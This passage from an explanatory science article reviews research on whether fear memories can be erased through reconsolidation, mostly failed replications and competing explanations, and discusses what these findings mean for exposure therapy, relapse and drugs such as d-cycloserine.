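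Other laboratories have mostly failed to repeat this result. *Are fear memories erasable?* reports two experiments, one with cues that people readily fear and one with neutral cues, to check whether the type of cue explained the early failures. Fear returned in both experiments, with or without the reminder. Anderson and colleagues conclude that only a minority of later experiments have found the benefit. The large replication they single out also found that fear returned with or without the reminder. They give its size as 244 people in their text and 124 in a table, either of which is large for this field.

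*Impact of a reminder/extinction procedure on threat-conditioned pupil size and skin conductance* repeated a further experiment by Schiller's team. In the original, 18 volunteers learned to fear two cues and were reminded of only one. In the repeat, with up to 68 people, fear of both cues returned equally. According to the paper, Schiller's team also never directly compared the two cues. They had found a clear return of fear for only one of them, but with so few people, that can happen by chance even when the two don't differ.

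Some attempts with propranolol, a blood pressure drug that people can safely take, have also failed. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation* found that taking it after a reminder did not weaken the fear. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, could not repeat a positive result from their own laboratory, though they warn that their data are not straightforward to interpret.

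Supporters reply that a memory becomes unstable only under the right conditions, for instance when the reminder is surprising enough to prompt an update but not so surprising that the learner stores a new memory. This is plausible and resembles the latent-cause theory, but the conditions have become hard to specify. Anderson and colleagues cite one experiment in which two reminders reduced the return of fear but one or four did not, whereas a single reminder had been enough for Schiller's team. If researchers can explain each failed experiment by adding a new condition, these failures can't count as evidence against the idea.

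*Extinction during memory reconsolidation blocks recovery of fear in adolescents* does report a success, and Carpenter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Kredlow's group in which the reminder reduced people's return of fear by 0.4 standard deviations on average. Many of the failed experiments were too small to rule out an effect of that size. The 68-person experiment, for example, was designed to detect a reduction of at least half a standard deviation. Overall, the evidence fits a modest benefit in some circumstances, or none, much better than the reliable rewriting that seemed likely after the first reports.

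Even if a reminder before extinction has a real benefit, that benefit might not come from rewriting the memory. *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* lists the possibility that the reminder simply makes extinction work better. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) add another possibility in *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*. They taught 79 people to fear two cues, reminded them of one before extinction, and tested separate groups at three delays.

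| Time of test after extinction | Cue with a reminder | Cue without a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | No return of fear | No return of fear |
| 6 hours | Fear returned | Fear returned |
| 24 hours | No return of fear | Fear returned |

Reconsolidation predicts the result at 24 hours, and here the direct comparison between the cues did show a difference. The result at 30 minutes needs another explanation, because storing a memory again is thought to take hours and should affect only the recalled memory. People who reported better control over unwanted thoughts showed less return of fear at 30 minutes. In a further experiment with 75 people, this short-term effect depended on the normal working of a region at the front of the brain involved in such control. The short-term effect therefore looks more like suppression than erasure. However, each group had only 26 or 27 people, so all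 of these results need to be repeated before further work relies on them.

No behavioural test can prove that a fear memory has been erased. If the fear returns, some of the memory must have survived. If it doesn't, the memory may be gone, or it may be well suppressed, or the experimenter may not have tried the place, delay or shock that would bring the fear back.

### When it pays to keep an old fear

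Gershman and colleagues point out that a rat is correct to infer a new cause when the shocks stop, because the experimenter has changed the rules. The experimenter could also change them back, and an animal that had erased its fear would then have to learn it again by getting hurt.

Suppose a predator leaves a valley. If the predator returns, an animal that has erased its fear loses 10,000 calories in the first attack, assuming it survives. An animal that keeps its fear runs needlessly 20 more times, when it enters a new part of the valley or comes back after a long absence, and uses 100 calories each time. Keeping the fear uses 2,000 calories in total, so it is worthwhile if the chance that the predator returns is above 2,000 ÷ 10,000, or 20%. If the first attack would probably be fatal, keeping the fear is worthwhile at a much lower chance. The moose that met wolves again after generations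 without them show what a population can lose when nothing has preserved the fear.

The same reasoning may explain why fear carries over to new places more easily than safety does. A rat in a third box has no evidence about whether the tone is dangerous there, so by the smoke detector principle it should run even if the old rule probably doesn't apply.

That defence is weaker for someone bitten once, twenty years ago. The dog that bit her is dead, and her chance of another bite was never high. But if her brain treats the calm dogs she met in treatment as a special case, the stored fear can come back, and she suffers each time it does. A relapse can also make her start avoiding dogs again, which kept her afraid before.

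Anderson and colleagues found fairly consistent evidence that fear returns more strongly in people with post-traumatic stress disorder. In one experiment, combat veterans with the disorder showed a return of fear, but their identical twins who had not seen combat did not, which suggests that the difference arose after the trauma and wasn't inherited. But an experiment with 226 people found no such difference, and there is little sign of one in other anxiety disorders.

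### What this means for exposure therapy

Therapists should probably assume that some of the fear will survive treatment. The safety-signal account suggests that repeating extinction in several places would reduce what is left. In the example above, extinction in one room took the tone from 0.66 to 0.33. In a second room, the tone would start at 0.33 with no protection from the room, and extinction would bring it to about 0.17. A third room would halve it again, to about 0.08. Carpenter and colleagues cite laboratory experiments and phobia trials in which varying the places or the feared things reduced renewal. The woman should therefore meet several dogs in the park, on the stairs and at a friend's house, rather than one dog many times in a therapist's office. Treatment near the place where the fear began may also help, because rats show less renewal when fear learning and extinction happened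 in the same box.

Carrying a reminder of treatment is easier but less dependable. Some patients take an object from their sessions with them to help them recall what they learned. According to *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, experiments with people afraid of spiders or public speaking have found modest benefits or none. The paper suggests that the objects, such as an unusual pen or a green clipboard, may not have been linked closely enough with the treatment.

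The theories disagree about whether a big surprise helps. According to Berwian and colleagues, Michelle Craske's group advises making the gap between what the patient fears and what happens as large as possible, because a big surprise strengthens the new memory of safety. In the latent-cause theory, a big surprise leads the learner to store the new experience separately and keep the old fear intact. Both could be right if surprise brings quick relief that then needs protecting from relapse. The five-year trial of agoraphobia described earlier gives no sign that an abrupt start leads to more relapse.

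That trial doesn't test gradual extinction, though. A patient who works up from a puppy to an Alsatian starts with milder cues and is never bitten, whereas the rats heard the same tone throughout while the shocks became steadily weaker or rarer. Therapists can't expose patients to steadily weaker dog bites, and the rat experiments suggest that doing so in a clinic years later might backfire. A similar approach may be possible for social fears, where a patient can practise with mostly friendly responses and an occasional cool one. Berwian and colleagues present such changes as hypotheses to test before they are used in treatment.

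Drugs might strengthen the memory of safety instead. The best-studied candidate is d-cycloserine, which improves extinction in rats. Anderson and colleagues report that it has repeatedly failed to reduce the return of fear in laboratory studies of people, while Carpenter and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a small benefit when patients took it with exposure therapy. Patients who took it and ended a session calm tended to do better than those on a placebo, but those who ended still afraid tended to do worse. The drug may strengthen whatever the patient has just learned, including that the session was frightening.

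It also makes sense to tell patients that fear may return and that its return doesn't mean the treatment failed. If a dog nips the woman a year later, she will probably feel afraid of other dogs too, including the ones she had come to trust. She should see one of those dogs again soon, before she starts crossing the road to avoid them.
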